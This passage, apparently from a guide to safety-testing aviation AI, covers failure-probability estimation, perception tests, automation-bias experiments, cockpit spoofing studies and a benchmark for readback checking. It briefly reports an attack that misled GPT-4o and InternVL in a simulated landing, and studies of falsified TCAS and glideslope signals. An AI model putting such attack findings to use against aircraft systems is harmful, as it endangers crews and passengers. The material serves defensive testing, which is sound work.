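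### Estimating how often failures happen

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The third requires the combined probability of every way to fail, including those no search has found.

Importance sampling deliberately draws dangerous conditions more often, then corrects for having done so. If *p* is the real likelihood of a set of conditions and *q* is the likelihood with which the test draws it, then over *N* runs

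estimated probability of failure = (1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of *p* ÷ *q* over the runs that failed.

Suppose an aircraft fails whenever a single gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 flights. Engineers could draw gusts from a bell curve centred on 4, so that about half the runs fail. A gust of exactly 4 then counts as *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, of a failure. A thousand such runs estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 7 percent. Ordinary random simulation would need about seven million runs to match that precision.

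But the estimate will be too low if the test gusts miss some of the failures. If a gust of 4 in the opposite direction also causes failure, the true probability is twice as high. Test gusts centred on +4 would almost never include one of −4, so the estimate would be half the true value, and the results would give no sign of the error.

Recent methods try to cover several such regions at once. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines several distributions, and *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches a transformed version of the problem. Both papers include tests on a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs, and notes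 that searches for individual failures usually cover only part of the failure space.

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into more common ones, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. For example, engineers could estimate how often two aircraft pass within five miles, then how often those aircraft pass within three, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of nine stages, each one in ten, would give one in a billion. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), testers of self-driving software said they already use similar techniques but have difficulty when a scenario has many variables.

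When each run takes a lot of computation, Moss and colleagues fit a statistical approximation to the results so far that is quick to evaluate. They use it to choose the next test, either where the approximation is uncertain, near the predicted boundary between success and failure, or inside a predicted failure region. They applied this method to a neural network that detects runways, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. At the time, the developers of an autonomous cargo aircraft were using the testing software to supplement their FAA certification work. Because the tests varied only angle and distance, they don't show how the detector performs in fog or with a dirty lens.

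### Language models that write scenarios

All these methods need a starting situation, and experts take a long time to write realistic ones. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) had language models write them for air traffic control. They converted a sector's routes into points 20 nautical miles apart. Each model then chose when aircraft would enter, on which routes and at which of two speeds.

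Most models had difficulty doing better than random placement when asked for a particular number of interacting pairs among ten aircraft. GPT-5 came close to perfect on this and the other three tests, so the task may well be easy for newer models. The tests left out altitude and counted aircraft as interacting if they came within 20 miles of each other, which is much farther apart than in a near-collision. For drones, *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) extends the use of language models to configuring the simulator and analysing the results.

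Scenarios written by a language model have no known probability, so counting failures across a thousand of them does not give a failure rate. They are more useful as starting points for adaptive stress testing, which searches for what would make each situation go wrong. Before that search, a program can count the interactions in each scenario and a controller can reject any that are unrealistic.

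### Cameras, weather and lighting

Learned perception needs its own tests, because small changes in an image can cause large errors. In a typical vision-based landing system, one network finds the runway, another locates features such as its corners, and a geometric calculation converts those into the aircraft's position. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a version that keeps the runway candidate with the highest confidence score. If that candidate is the wrong runway, the system can guide the aircraft to the wrong place even if the later stages work correctly.

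Tests of taxiing systems show how misleading ordinary conditions can be. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 runs of a camera-based controller under four types of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. But every run took place between 9 am and 3 pm, and the researchers point out that real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and paint spots.

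*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) searched a wider range of conditions for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. TaxiNet did very well at noon but badly at another time of day when the runway was also bright and clear. The researchers varied the cloud and removed shadows to look for the cause. When they replayed the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimate, the aircraft met its requirement every time, which showed that the fault was in the network rather than the steering controller.

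Another study of the same task, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), worked out which starting positions would take the aircraft off the runway. The network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as something to follow. From some positions the aircraft failed in the morning but succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see, and from others it failed only at night. Testing only the conditions that look hardest to a person would miss some of these failures. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), covers morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies.

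A landing system that miscalculates its position is much less dangerous if it also reports that the estimate is uncertain. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) calculates a limit on the likely position error, even if the network has made an undetected mistake in locating a runway corner. If that limit is too large for a safe landing, the system reports itself as unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. A red team should therefore look for cases where the real error exceeds the calculated limit while the system still reports itself as available.

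Finding such cases requires an independent record of the aircraft's true position. *PASS* (2026), a simulator for landings in very poor visibility, supplies the exact flight path and runway geometry. It can also add birds that hide parts of the runway while keeping the path and geometry the same, so engineers can attribute any change in the error to the birds.

### Patterns that mislead a camera

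Someone could also deliberately place a misleading pattern where a camera will see it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patterns in a desert and found that they had no effect on networks that detect objects from above. But the attack in *CHAI* (2025) misled models that interpret both images and text. In a landing task with simulated rain, it succeeded 72 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 62.5 percent against InternVL.

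The two results come from different models and different kinds of attack, so both may be right. A rain filter alters only the picture, whereas real rain can also wet the pattern or cover the lens. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), if software inserts a pattern a couple of pixels out of place, its appearance can change sharply from frame to frame, and the digital test may exaggerate the attack's strength. The team should confirm any successful attack with correct perspective and lighting, and then with a printed pattern on a closed site.

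### When the search misleads

A wrong disturbance model ranks failures in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent, but many real faults persist. Suppose a pilot's worn headset adds one standard deviation of noise to each of 20 syllables in a message to the invented readback checker. If the model treats the noise in each syllable as independent, the relative log-likelihood is 20 × (−0.5), or −10. If it treats the worn headset as a single disturbance, the relative log-likelihood is −0.5. Assuming independence would therefore make an everyday fault look about 13,000 times less likely than it is.

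Warner and colleagues base their error model on the accuracy required of the truck's sensors, and argue that a sensor meeting this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. The requirement limits the size of the errors but not how they are correlated over time, and a small steady error could be worse than a larger one that keeps changing direction.

Engineers can treat the headset as one disturbance that lasts for the whole message. They should compare simulated disturbances with recordings not used to build the model, then repeat the search under other plausible models. A failure that ranks near the top under every model deserves priority. The operational design domain can help if it gives distributions as well as ranges, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* requires. A range limits the search but doesn't determine which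 failure to report first.

Faults in the simulator are another problem, because a search can exploit them as readily as faults in the product. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated runway images with three virtual globes and two flight simulators. They had to discard about a quarter of the planned images. In some, the camera was underground, and in others the runway was missing its markings or had a wildly uneven surface. The position of the same runway could also differ by several metres between sources. The remaining 110,000 images cover only good weather, so they cannot support any claim about fog.

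If a failure appears in one simulator, engineers should replay it in a more detailed one or with images from another source. If the failure does not recur, they need to find out which simulator is wrong. Missing features can also distort results, as in Lee and colleagues' simulator, which left out the effect of the early traffic alerts that pilots receive before any instruction to climb or descend. This omission made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they would be in real flight.

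Engineers can also check the simulator against flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and engineers used the data to correct and validate their simulations. Crews cannot safely fly a near-collision, but they can fly the same paths with extra vertical separation. Engineers can then simulate that safer version and compare the timing of its warnings with those in flight. After the scripted tests, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in unscripted encounters, which showed that its traffic alerts still needed changes.

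An exact failure definition can also exclude near-failures. Under the usual definition, a run in which two aircraft pass 510 feet apart at the same altitude counts as a success. In the truck experiment, the generative method produced nine collisions and ten more runs in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. The team should record the smallest margin in every run and repeat the search with a wider limit.

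Excusing failures requires equal care. Warner and colleagues call four of the nine collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. On average, though, runs crossed the 1.5-second warning threshold 2.24 seconds before impact and reached that braking limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might have prevented some of those four collisions.

A long list of failures may contain the same one many times. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns that counting similar failures separately biases the results. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring coverage, which is how much of the full variety of failures a method reproduces. Measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, so it is more practical for small test problems than for a product that rarely fails.

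Warner and colleagues instead grouped their failures statistically by the pattern of sensor errors and found three main types. For errors in forward distance, the three strongest patterns explained only 40 percent of the variation, so the groups are a rough summary and an expert should still look at examples from each. If 280 of the readback checker's 300 missed warnings came from static over the word "four", the team should report one failure with 280 examples, then penalise that pattern in the reward and search again.

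## Testing people and the AI together

A simulation search can show that the readback checker misses errors when static covers the word "four", but not whether the controller would have heard the wrong altitude anyway. The checker is safer in use than its test scores suggest if controllers catch most of its mistakes, but more dangerous if they listen less closely because it usually catches errors. To find out, the red team has to have qualified people work with the AI and observe what they do when it is wrong. People's behaviour is part of the result in these tests, whereas in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examiners judge the work of an AI controller.

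### Automation bias and how to measure it

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, without checking. It produces commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. Omission errors matter more for the readback checker, because its most dangerous failure is not giving a warning when one is needed.

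The bias depends partly on how much work it takes to disagree with the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A controller who doubts a readback has to make another call on a busy frequency, so a test in which people can disagree by clicking a button would probably understate the bias.

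A red team can measure people's performance with the checker in five ways:

| Measure | For the readback checker |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | Share of the checker's mistakes, including missing warnings, that the controller does not catch |
| Rejection of right advice | Share of correct warnings that the controller dismisses or ignores |
| Time to detect | Seconds from the end of a wrong readback until the controller starts to correct it |
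| Workload | The controller's own rating, and how well the controller keeps up with other duties |
| Recovery | Whether the pilot has the right instruction before two aircraft come too close, and with how much time to spare |

How often people follow an aid when it is right needs to be read together with how often they follow it when it is wrong. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose between manoeuvres with help from an automated aid. They followed it 75.3 percent of the time when it was right and 56.6 percent when it was wrong, so they noticed some of its errors but went along with most of them. Making the aid more transparent did not help. People with the transparent version followed wrong advice 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

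People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment covered only commission errors, so it gives little guidance on a tool that fails silently.

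Questionnaires alone would miss much of this behaviour. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes how researchers in the European JARVIS project recorded pilots' eye movements and decisions as they flew with a digital assistant, then asked about their trust in it. Eye tracking could also show whether a controller still checks an aircraft's assigned level after each readback.

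### How a useful tool can let more errors through

The rates in this example are invented. A controller working alone misses 20 percent of condition errors, such as a pilot leaving out "after passing RIVER". The checker misses 40 percent of them. If the controller listened as carefully as before and corrected every error the checker flagged, only 20 percent of that 40 percent, or 8 percent, would get through. But the controller has come to rely on the checker and misses 60 percent of the errors that it misses. The share that gets through is

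0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, or 24 percent,

which is worse than the 20 percent without the checker. For condition errors, the checker helps only if the controller catches more than half of the ones it misses.

The average miss rate across all errors can still fall. Suppose 1,000 wrong readbacks consist of 100 condition errors and 900 wrong numbers. The controller alone misses 20 percent of each type. The checker misses only 5 percent of the wrong numbers, and the controller again misses 60 percent of those.

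| Type of error | Total | Missed by the controller alone | Missed with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 900 | 180 | 27 |
| Condition | 100 | 20 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 51 (5.1%) |

The average alone would show that the tool removes about three-quarters of missed errors, but a controller whose sector depends heavily on conditional instructions would be worse off with it. The team should therefore report each type of error separately.

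Automation bias may not explain the whole rise from 20 to 60 percent. Static that makes the software miss errors also makes the pilot harder for a person to hear, so the errors the checker misses may also be harder for people to catch. To separate the two causes, the team can play the same errors to controllers who don't have the checker. An earlier experiment, *Automation*, made this comparison with a different decision aid, using the same events and tasks with and without it. The aid led people to miss problems it failed to report, but modestly improved their performance on the other events.

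*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar pattern in an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines for simulated patients with correct software support, incorrect support or none. In the simplest scenarios, correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3 percent compared with no support, while incorrect support increased them by 33.3 percent. Whether such a tool helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes.

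### Designing the test

The team first builds scenarios that resemble a working day. For the readback checker, a session could last 90 minutes in a simulated sector, with the controller's usual display, phone calls from neighbouring sectors and people playing the pilots. If controllers had only readbacks to check, they could give them all their attention and would catch errors they might miss on duty.

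Next, the team plants AI errors. The best ones are failures found in earlier tests of the model or the simulator, because invented errors may be too obvious. The errors should include both missing and false warnings. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that earlier research found these two types of error affect people's compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (taking no action when there isn't one) differently.

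The team has to plant errors more often than they would occur naturally, but not so often that controllers start to expect them. At the rates assumed for the checker (120 readbacks an hour, one in 200 wrong, and a tenth of those condition errors), it would take about 4,200 hours to observe 100 condition errors that the checker missed. The team could instead plant a random number of errors in each session, from zero to four, and tell controllers only that the checker, like any equipment, can be wrong. At an average of two per session, 50 sessions would produce 100 missed warnings.

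Controllers also need time to develop the trust they would have in a real tool. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong this often, so these figures do not predict what happens in a hospital.

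The test needs sessions without the AI and sessions in which the AI is right, for comparison. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman studied how the reliability of a conflict-warning tool affected experienced controllers' performance and mental workload. For the readback checker, each controller could work some sessions without it, some in which it catches every planted readback error, and some in which it misses them. No controller should hear the same scenario twice, so the team rotates the scenarios among the three conditions. The team also varies the order of the conditions, because people improve with practice and then get tired.

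Even a large exercise may not show whether the checker makes things worse. If controllers miss 60 of 100 errors that the checker missed, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Assuming the checker's own miss rate is 40 percent, as measured in tests on recordings, between 20 and 28 percent of condition errors would get past both. If controllers working alone missed 20 of 100, their true miss rate could be from about 12 to 28 percent. The team could not yet conclude that the checker makes things worse, but it could reject the optimistic estimate that only 8 percent of errors would get through. The true margins would be wider, because the results include several errors per controller.

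Participants should be qualified and tested on the kind of work they normally do. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several experiments reporting automation bias had used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found none used experts on suitable tasks. But Dratsch and colleagues also used experts on a familiar task and found a large effect, so expertise does not guarantee resistance to automation bias.

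Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had not reported (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. If controllers normally work in pairs, the team should test them in pairs and not assume that the second controller will catch what the first one misses.

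After each session, the team compares the recordings with what participants remember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember cues they had expected to see but that were not there. An interviewer should therefore ask what the controller noticed before revealing the planted errors, and treat the answer as evidence of what the controller was thinking rather than of what happened.

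The design also raises ethical questions, because the team misleads people about equipment and may make them believe they have caused an accident. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan. Participants should consent in advance to working with equipment that may fail without notice, and be free to leave at any time. During the debrief, the team explains every planted error so that nobody returns to work with a false idea of how the real equipment behaves.

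### Two crashes after wrong advice

*A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 23 pilots flew recreated accidents in a simulator. Twelve had LISA, an agent that compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The other 11 had Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could search aircraft manuals and other aviation documents but answered only when asked.

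Both scenarios used a fully loaded Beech G36, a single-engine airplane, at the mountain airport of Telluride, Colorado, in extreme heat that reduced its performance. In the first, the engine was not producing full power, turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the pilot passed only by not attempting to take off. In the second, the engine worked, and the pilot had to climb to 14,500 feet. One runway led towards a canyon, and the aircraft needed its flaps up.

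With LISA, 80 percent of the pilots passed the first scenario and all of them passed the second. With the language model, none passed the first and 36 percent passed the second. Only two of the 11 pilots in the language model group used the model in the second scenario. It recommended extending the flaps slightly for take-off, which suits most training aircraft but not this one, and both pilots crashed.

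Arnold and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "led directly to two crashes", but in their results that its advice contributed to them. The second wording is safer. Seven of the 11 pilots crashed, including both who consulted the model. If the model had made no difference, there would still be a 38 percent chance that both of those pilots were among the seven. The evidence against the model is that its advice was wrong, made the aircraft perform worse, and confirmed a mistake that many pilots were already inclined to make. That is enough for a red-team finding, but not for an estimate of how often such advice causes accidents.

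The gap between the two groups is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. LISA received live flight data and could speak without being asked. The language model received only a description of the aircraft and the airports, so it couldn't detect that the engine was weak, and a pilot who hadn't noticed had no reason to ask. A simple alarm for low engine speed might have done as well as LISA in the first scenario. The study also had no group without an assistant. The closest substitute is the nine pilots who ignored the language model in the second scenario, four of whom succeeded.

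The researchers have an interest in the result. They built both systems, and Robertson is president of Dynamic Object Language Labs. Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025) reports that the team is turning LISA into a line of "First Officer" products. Their choices in the study favoured LISA, although their interest doesn't show that they chose a weak competitor or convenient scenarios. LISA draws on accident reports, and both scenarios closely follow real accidents. The paper does not mention removing the reports on those accidents from LISA's records, so LISA may have had the answers in advance. Neither scenario was an ordinary flight, which would have shown how often LISA gives unnecessary warnings. The results also exclude pilots who refused to fly, although refusing was a safe choice.

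In a fairer repeat of the test, outsiders would choose accidents that LISA has no record of and mix them with uneventful flights. The language model would receive the same live data as LISA, and a third group of participants would fly without an assistant. Claude 3 Opus is long out of date, and a current model might get the flap setting right.

The debriefs also showed that some pilots gave the language model a middling score because they had hardly used it or did not want to offend the evaluators. Others were deeply affected by their simulated crashes and took part in longer exit interviews.

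### Flights with an assistant

A team from Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a similar idea in flight. Cassidy Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 of the school's pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without an AI assistant and once with it. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched checklists and manuals for guidance on hard-to-diagnose faults. The researchers measured the pilots' workload, decision-making and ability to find the cause of a fault.

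Having each pilot fly both with and without the assistant removes differences in skill between groups. However, if every pilot used the assistant in the same scenario, and that scenario was the easier of the two, the assistant would look better than it is. Half the pilots should use the assistant in one scenario and half in the other, and Beach does not say whether they did.

The team was still analysing the results when Beach wrote, and no paper on them appears to have been published since. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's earlier assistant for a flight simulator, which used live flight data, weather and aircraft documents. Beach does not mention any planted AI errors. Unless the assistant happened to make mistakes, even excellent results would not show how pilots respond to wrong advice. Planting errors in a real aircraft would be risky, so they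 belong in a simulator like Stanford's full-motion one, which the team used for failures too dangerous to attempt in flight.

Productivity trials can leave the same gap. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center paired human controllers with a digital controller in simulations. Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that these teams handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, but mentions no planted errors. A controller handling that much more traffic may have less time to notice the digital controller's mistakes.

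### Seconds before a warning

A correct warning is useless if it arrives too late to act on. In *AIRHILT*, Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) built an open simulator for measuring this delay in assistants that combine radio speech, camera images and aircraft positions. In one scenario, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01 and the pilot reads back runway 19. The controller answers "roger" and later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

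The researchers ran this scenario and three other kinds of runway conflict ten times each, with varying visibility and radio noise. On average, their trial assistant gave its first warning 7.66 seconds after the conflict began. Speech recognition took 5.88 seconds, image recognition about 0.4 and producing the spoken warning about 0.9. These figures do not add up exactly to the total because the steps are timed from different moments. If speech recognition is timed from when someone begins to talk, the 5.88 seconds includes the time taken to speak the message.

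People also add delay. In the earlier example, the controller needed 5 seconds to notice a warning and begin speaking, then 3 more to give the correction. With AIRHILT's average delay, the total is nearly 16 seconds, during which an aircraft landing at 140 knots covers more than a kilometre. Faster speech recognition would reduce the total most, and Garib and colleagues had not yet tried to optimise the assistant for speed.

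The team also has not yet run controlled studies with pilots or controllers, so its figures describe only the software's part of the delay. With people in the simulator, the team could measure the whole sequence, from the wrong readback to the moment the aircraft is safe. The average also does not show how many conflicts the assistant missed or how many false warnings it gave.

### Falsified signals with pilots in the loop

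An attack on a cockpit system may do less harm than engineers expect if the crew handles it well, or more if the crew switches off something it needs. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to simulated attacks on three systems that do not use AI. A university ethics committee approved the study. The pilots knew the study concerned cyberattacks but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. Each pilot flew a practice flight, then one flight per attack, with a short interview after each attack.

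In the first case, shortly before landing, a false ground-proximity alarm instructed pilots to pull up. Twenty of the 30 abandoned the approach, and 11 of those switched the system off before trying again. In the second, the collision avoidance system, TCAS, repeatedly instructed them to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Pilots who reduced its alert level did so after following an average of 4.5 instructions. By the end, 15 had set it to announce traffic without giving instructions, and 11 had switched it off. Most had realised that the other aircraft were false, but the attack still left them with less protection against real ones.

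The third attack falsified the radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway and set off no alarm. Twenty-six pilots abandoned their first approach, at an average height of 930 feet and with about a minute left before touchdown. Most noticed the problem only when they could see the runway lights, and several said it would have been much harder in poor visibility.

The pilots' behaviour led the researchers to judge the false ground alarm less serious than they had first thought. The attack on TCAS worried the pilots most. Twenty-eight of the 30 thought it had made the flight less safe, and the pilots responded in many different ways because they had no checklist for it.

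The study has limits that a red team could avoid. All the pilots met the attacks in the same order, so they may have been more suspicious by the last one. They flew alone with generic controls, and 26 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. The number of false aircraft also revealed the attack, since some pilots said they normally receive one such instruction a year at most. Some pilots warned that this kind of training could teach them to ignore real alarms, so the debrief has to make clear which warnings they must still obey.

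In a similar attack on the readback checker, someone could transmit speech that triggers false warnings until controllers mute the checker, without having to hide any errors from it. To test this in an isolated simulator, the red team can feed false warnings to the display and record how many it takes before a controller mutes the checker. The team can then plant real readback errors to see how many the controller catches unaided, and whether the controller remembers to switch the checker back on.

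## Scoring the findings and judging what a clean result proves

At the end of testing, the red team has a list of failures and a much longer record of trials without failures. Simple totals of either can mislead because a misheard altitude matters more than a misheard greeting, and red-team trials are not a sample of ordinary use.

### Weighting errors by the harm they could cause

Most accuracy measures count every error equally. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for air traffic control that gives more weight to errors that could do more harm. The benchmark extends the earlier study of taxi instructions at Changi Airport and has two parts. In the first, a model reads transcripts of 500 real instructions from US and European radio traffic and must identify each action, such as a climb, and its details. Five controllers labelled the correct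 answers by hand. For the second, the researchers made 1,000 readbacks by altering correct ones in controlled ways.

The weights come from a survey of 40 controllers, 30 of them in China and five each in Singapore and India. The controllers rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of detail, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers divided each average rating by the highest average and rounded the results to a few levels. Callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8 and received a weight of 1.0. Execution conditions averaged 5.1 and received 0.5, while frequencies and speeds received 0.4.

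The linear score for an action is the share of the total weight that the model recovered:

linear score = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of detail *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the model got that detail right and 0 if it did not. The geometric score is

geometric score = exp(Σ *wᵢ* ln(*ε* + *mᵢ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢ*)

where *ε* is a smoothing constant of 10⁻⁵ that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A correct detail leaves this score almost unchanged, but a missed one multiplies it by *ε* raised to that detail's share of the total weight. If the model misses the action itself, both scores are zero.

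For example, in an instruction to descend to 24,000 feet after passing RIVER, the callsign and altitude each have a weight of 1.0 and the condition has a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2.5.

| Missed detail | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.60 | (10⁻⁵) to the power 0.4 = 0.01 |
| Condition | 2.0 ÷ 2.5 = 0.80 | (10⁻⁵) to the power 0.2 = 0.10 |

A real output had the same scores as the first row. Claude Haiku 4.5 left the callsign out of an instruction to climb, so nobody could tell which aircraft should obey it. The output still scored 0.889 on the ordinary measure and 0.60 on the linear score, but 0.01 on the geometric score.

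The geometric values are better for ranking errors than for measuring how much worse one is than another. Missing the condition would score 0.25 with a constant of 10⁻³ but 0.04 with 10⁻⁷. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant across four orders of magnitude did not change their published scores, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, although the ranking of models may well stay the same. Longer instructions also reduce the penalty. With two more conditions in the same instruction, missing the altitude would score about 0.04 instead of 0.01, even though the aircraft would be in the same danger.

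### How the models scored

Chang and colleagues tested eight models "zero-shot", giving each the task and definitions but no worked examples. The table's ordinary measure is F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it found. The last column gives the share of instructions for which the model recovered every action and detail.

| Model | Ordinary (F1) | Linear | Geometric | Everything recovered |
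|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary scores overstate how reliable a model would be in operation. The evidence supports this, but the controllers' weights explain little of the gap between the ordinary and geometric scores. GPT-5.4's linear score, which uses those weights, is higher than its ordinary score. When the researchers weighted every detail equally, the model's geometric score fell only from 0.541 to 0.530. The gap comes mainly from the geometric formula, in which several easy details can't make up for a missing one. Across the eight models, 61 percent of the actions that scored below 0.10 did so because of a single missed detail.

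Execution conditions were the biggest problem. Models missed one of these conditions in about half of those low-scoring actions, and making conditions optional raised GPT-5.4's geometric score to 0.71. Some of the counted errors were harmless because the scoring requires the exact words under the exact label. GPT-5.4 kept the heading number in 86 of the 93 instructions that gave one, but models often put the number under the same label as the turn, which counted as a missed heading.

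To check the scores against expert opinion, the researchers had controllers rate 200 outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the instruction's meaning. The geometric score correlated at 0.68 with these ratings, compared with 0.59 for the linear score and 0.44 for the ordinary one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring the correlations shows that the geometric score accounts for about 46 percent of the variation in the ratings and the ordinary score for about 19 percent. The geometric score is clearly better, but it leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

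Chang and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to estimate how often errors happen in live traffic or to decide whether a model is ready for service. Its altered readbacks don't capture all the ways pilots speak, and the weights would need new expert input in any other field. The researchers ran the tests in April and May 2026 and did not cover every commercial model, so newer ones may do better. Further training raised several models' scores, but not to a level the researchers consider good enough for operational use.

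### Errors that a model underrates

In the second part of the benchmark, a model compares each readback with the instruction and rates it as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. The set has 300 readbacks at each of the first three levels and 100 at the last. A dangerous downgrade occurs when the model rates an error as less serious than the experts did. The published rate divides these downgrades by all 1,000 readbacks. The last column below divides them by the 700 faulty ones, because a correct readback can't be downgraded.

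| Model | Correctly judged right or wrong | Correct risk level | Downgrade rate | Share of faulty readbacks downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 48.5% | 0.459 | 66% |
| Qwen-Plus | 77.8% | 53.0% | 0.049 | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 24.4% | 0.031 | 4% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same geometric scores in the first part, 0.338 and 0.343, but their downgrade rates differed ninefold. A team that tested only whether a model could extract an instruction's details would have missed this difference.

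A low downgrade rate is not enough either, because a model could achieve a rate of zero by calling every readback extreme, and controllers would soon ignore a checker that did that. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate in the table, but at telling right readbacks from wrong ones it scored barely above the 70 percent that a program would get by calling every readback wrong.

The rate also combines errors that would have very different effects. If the readback checker rated an extreme error as critical or a high-risk error as correct, either would be a one-level downgrade, but the controller would still get a warning in the first case and none in the second. A second measure in the benchmark, which accounts for the size of each downgrade, implies that more than nine in ten of GPT-4o-mini's downgrades were by a single level. Neither measure shows how many of these errors the model accepted as correct,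 so the red team should report missed warnings separately.

Fixed risk levels also ignore differences in traffic. The benchmark always rates an omitted condition as high risk, its lowest level for a faulty readback. But the omission could send an aircraft into crossing traffic, as in the RIVER example, or affect nobody on a quiet night. Aviation's severity classes use the worst credible effect, so the red team should judge the omission by the traffic that could plausibly be there, not by an average rating. It should also keep the severity classes separate, because in a combined score a hundred fewer false warnings could hide one new way to miss an altitude.

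### What a run without failures proves

Severity determines how rare a failure has to be, so the team next needs to know how often it happens. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 percent:

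(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

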